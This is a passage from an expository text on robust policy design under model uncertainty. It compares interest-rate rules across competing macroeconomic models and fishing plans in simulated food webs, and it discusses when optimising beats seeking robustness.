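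A few losses are negative because these rules can use forecasts, which gives them a slight advantage. The rule in the last row minimises the average loss over all five models. Its loss is at most 19% in any of them, whereas the rule for the Fuhrer–Moore model has a loss of 831% in the small stylised one. Inflation and output are very persistent in the Fuhrer–Moore model, so its best rule responds to the output gap expected a year ahead. That forecast is probably much less useful in the stylised model, where disturbances fade quickly.

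The exact coefficients of the average rule hardly matter. Levin and colleagues rounded them to get

i(t) = i(t−1) + 0.4(π forecast − π*) + 0.4y

If the bank expects inflation to be one point above target in a year and output is half a percent below its sustainable level, it raises the rate by 0.2 points. The rounded rule loses between 1% and 16% across the five models.

The losses in the table are for a bank that forecasts with the correct model but takes its rule from a wrong one. When the bank also used the wrong model for forecasting, losses usually rose, though some fell. In one case, with λ = 1, the loss rose from 3% to 32%. No loss exceeded 50% in the cases tested.

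### Why closely fitted rules transfer badly

The models in these studies nearly all assume that people form accurate expectations about future policy. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, made the test harder by including a model in which people respond only to the past. Their other two models were a purely forward-looking one and one that mixes both kinds of behaviour. They also added a penalty for large changes in the interest rate. These are the losses above the best attainable in each model, in percent, for a bank that weighs output and inflation equally and gives interest-rate changes half as much weight:

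| Rule | Forward-looking | Mixed | Backward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the forward-looking model | 0 | 84 | Unstable |
| Optimal for the mixed model | 144 | 0 | 68 |
| Optimal for the backward-looking model | 49 | 32 | 0 |
| Three coefficients, lowest average loss | 26 | 15 | 12 |
| Six coefficients, lowest average loss | 25 | 16 | 11 |
| Three coefficients, lowest worst loss | 27 | 10 | 89 |

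By the same measure, the US economy's loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s, so a loss of 12% to 26% is fairly modest.

The instability in the first row comes from setting ρ = 1.5, which makes each quarter's interest rate start from one and a half times the last one. This works very well in the forward-looking model, where it is part of the best three-coefficient rule. People who expect rates to keep climbing cut their spending at once, so inflation falls and rates never have to climb very far. In the backward-looking model nobody reacts to expected rates, so the rule produces larger and larger swings.

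A rule with more coefficients can exploit more of these features, which helps in the model that has them, but the features differ from model to model. When Levin and Williams optimised a rule for average performance across all three models, increasing the number of coefficients from three to six made almost no difference, because few of the extra adjustments helped in every model.

A simple rule is not necessarily robust, however. When optimised for a single model, the three-coefficient rule came close to the best attainable result in that model but was about as fragile in the others as the fully optimal policy. The version optimised for the mixed model lost 581% in the backward-looking model. Simple rules looked safer in the 1998 study, probably because all four of its models were forward-looking.

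Designing for small errors around one model doesn't solve the problem either. For the forward-looking model, it calls for an even higher ρ, which makes the backward-looking economy unstable. This illustrates Sniedovich's objection to looking for robustness only near a best estimate. Similarly, in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005) found that a rule that stabilises only wage growth nearly matched the optimal policy and held up well when the parameters changed, but the optimal policy itself depended heavily on how wage contracts were modelled.

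The last row of the table shows that a worst-case rule can greatly increase the loss in one model for a small reduction in another. The mixed model has high losses under any policy, so the minimax rule mainly limits the loss in that model. Compared with the average rule, it reduces that loss from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises the loss in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. Most central bankers would probably reject that trade-off.

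Levin and Williams then tested the average rule in five models they had not used to design it. It lost between 5% and 52%, compared with 12% to 26% in the original three. The wider range is a better guide to how much a robust rule would lose in practice, since the real economy isn't one of the design models either.

### Flat and steep losses

How much performance a compromise policy gives up depends on how quickly the loss rises as policy moves away from the optimum. Levin and Williams borrow the engineering term "fault tolerance" for this. A model is fault tolerant if the loss stays nearly flat around the best policy, and intolerant if it rises steeply.

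The logistic fishery is quite tolerant, because a harvest rate 20% below the best one reduces the long-run catch by only 4%. Suppose two models recommend different policies. If both are tolerant, a policy between the two does well in each. If only one is intolerant, the manager can stay close to the intolerant model's optimum and lose little in the other. If both are intolerant, no compromise does well in both.

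That last case arises when a central bank cares about inflation and steady interest rates but not about output. In the two models with forward-looking behaviour, the best rule then hardly responds to the output gap, because the bank can control inflation through expectations. In the backward-looking model, the best rule responds strongly, because the bank can affect inflation only by changing output. The rule that performs best on average loses 127% in the forward-looking model, 61% in the mixed one and 38% in the backward-looking one.

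The form of the rule can also make the performance loss from robustness look larger than it is. In the five-model study, a bank that cared only about inflation did badly with the best average rule based on a one-year forecast, which lost 139% in the stylised model. But Levin and colleagues note that a rule using current and past data could do very well in all five models.

### Fishing plans for whole food webs

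*Maximum sustainable yield from interacting fish stocks in an uncertain world* (Farcas and Rossberg, 2016) compared ten types of fishing plan on 37 simulated food webs. Each web had about 2,000 species, including 9 to 38 kinds of fish. The simulated managers knew the size of every stock, but their model of how the fish affect each other was much simpler than the simulated ecosystem. They refitted the model every 50 years.

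Some plans tried to maximise the total catch. Others aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory. Suppose a separate fleet catches each species. The fleets are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them can increase its own long-term catch by changing only its own fishing rate. This table gives the total catch as a percentage of the highest that a computer search could find:

| How the managers carried out the plan | Nash plan | Total-catch plan |
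|---|---|---|
| Fixed fishing rates | 50.6 | 33.9 |
| Fixed fishing rates, cautious targets | 56.7 | 56.1 |
| Target stock sizes | 70.6 | 57.0 |
| Target stock sizes, cautious targets | 73.3 | 85.0 |
| Self-adjusting rates | 71.7 | 76.4 |

A plan that ignored interactions between species, modelled on European Union practice, reached 51.7%. The standard errors are around 3 percentage points.

Without cautious targets, the plans designed to maximise the total catch produced less than the Nash plans. Farcas and Rossberg attribute this to structural instability, meaning that small changes in conditions can cause large changes in population sizes. Small errors in the managers' model can then lead to very different targets.

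For example, suppose two competing stocks are identical, each has a carrying capacity of 100 units when alone, and each slows the other's growth 90% as much as it slows its own. The total catch is highest with about 26 units of each. If the manager overestimates one growth rate by 5%, underestimates the other by 5% and gets everything else right, the calculated targets are about 51 units and 1 unit. Aiming for these targets reduces the total catch by only about 5%, but it nearly eliminates one stock.

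Cautious targets stay closer to the ecosystem's present state, where the simple model is more reliable. They raised the total-catch plan from 57% to 85% when managers aimed for target stock sizes, well ahead of the Nash plan. Maximising total catch was therefore better once managers allowed for errors in their model. Farcas and Rossberg still see a case for the Nash plan, because a total-catch plan may require some fleets to catch less so that others can catch more, and the fleets may not agree.

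The self-adjusting fishing rates achieve robustness with little loss of performance. For a single logistic stock of size B, growth per fish is r − GB, where G measures how strongly crowding slows growth. If the fleet always fishes at the rate GB, the stock settles at r/(2G), which is half its carrying capacity and gives the highest sustainable catch. The manager needs to know G but not r, and the rule stays optimal if r changes.

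A minimum standard can also be added with almost no loss of performance. Farcas and Rossberg added a requirement that managers never deliberately reduce a stock below 10% of its unfished size. Under the cautious total-catch plan with target stock sizes, the share of fish species that survived rose from 70% to 92%, while the catch hardly changed, from 85.0% to 85.5%.

These simulations leave out survey errors and random variation in the number of young fish, and they value a tonne of every species equally. Every plan relied on targets or rates that the managers calculated from a model. The study shows that some objectives and methods of control withstand model errors better than others, but it doesn't compare optimising with testing a list of proposals on many models.

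### Simple procedures and full assessments

In 2015, Helena Geromont and Doug Butterworth examined what would have happened to four North Atlantic fish stocks over about 20 years if managers had used simple formulas based on survey results, instead of full stock assessments, to set catch limits. The formulas would have given similar catches at similar risk, with much steadier limits from year to year.

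This kind of comparison uses real data, but researchers have to reconstruct how each stock would have responded to catches that nobody took. Much of the information for that reconstruction comes from full assessments, so the result is better evidence against using an assessment to set the catch every year than against doing assessments at all. The comparison is also between simple procedures and what managers actually did, which may not have been the best policy under any model.

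### When optimising is the better choice

Well-supported probabilities favour optimising, but how confident a decision-maker needs to be depends on the losses. In the simplified choice between two lake strategies, the town needed 97% confidence because the loss from overestimating the threshold was about 37 times the loss from underestimating it. The central bank that doesn't care about output needs less confidence. If it gives the backward-looking model a probability above about 57% and divides the rest equally between the other two, the policy that is optimal for that model has a lower expected loss than the best average rule. The bank could do better still by optimising a new rule for its actual probabilities.

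When losses rise steeply as a policy moves away from the optimum, a standard of "good enough" may admit policies that perform far below the best, which strengthens the case for optimising and for finding out which model is right. If losses are flat, a decision-maker gains little from the last few percent of performance and can instead choose a policy that also works in other models.

Optimising is also attractive when the problem is small enough to optimise over all the candidate models at once. Levin and Williams had only three coefficients to choose and three models, so they could search for the rule with the lowest average loss. Their most robust rules came from optimisation. The large losses in their study come from optimising a policy for one model and then using it in another. That is a realistic mistake, but it doesn't fairly test what optimisation can do.

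*An Optimization-Based Framework to Dynamically Schedule Hospital Beds in a Pandemic* (2025) compares a hospital plan based on average forecasts with one that prepares for a range of demand. When the study's measure of forecast error was 0.3, where zero means no uncertainty, the robust plan cost about $285 million and the average-based plan about $413 million. An optimiser produced both plans, so the saving came from accounting for uncertainty.

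A fairer test would give both methods the same models and computing time, then compare their policies on models that neither had used. The closest example here is the test of the average interest-rate rule in five new models, but it didn't include a rule chosen by setting minimum standards. The neural networks trained to manage walleye haven't been tested this way either.
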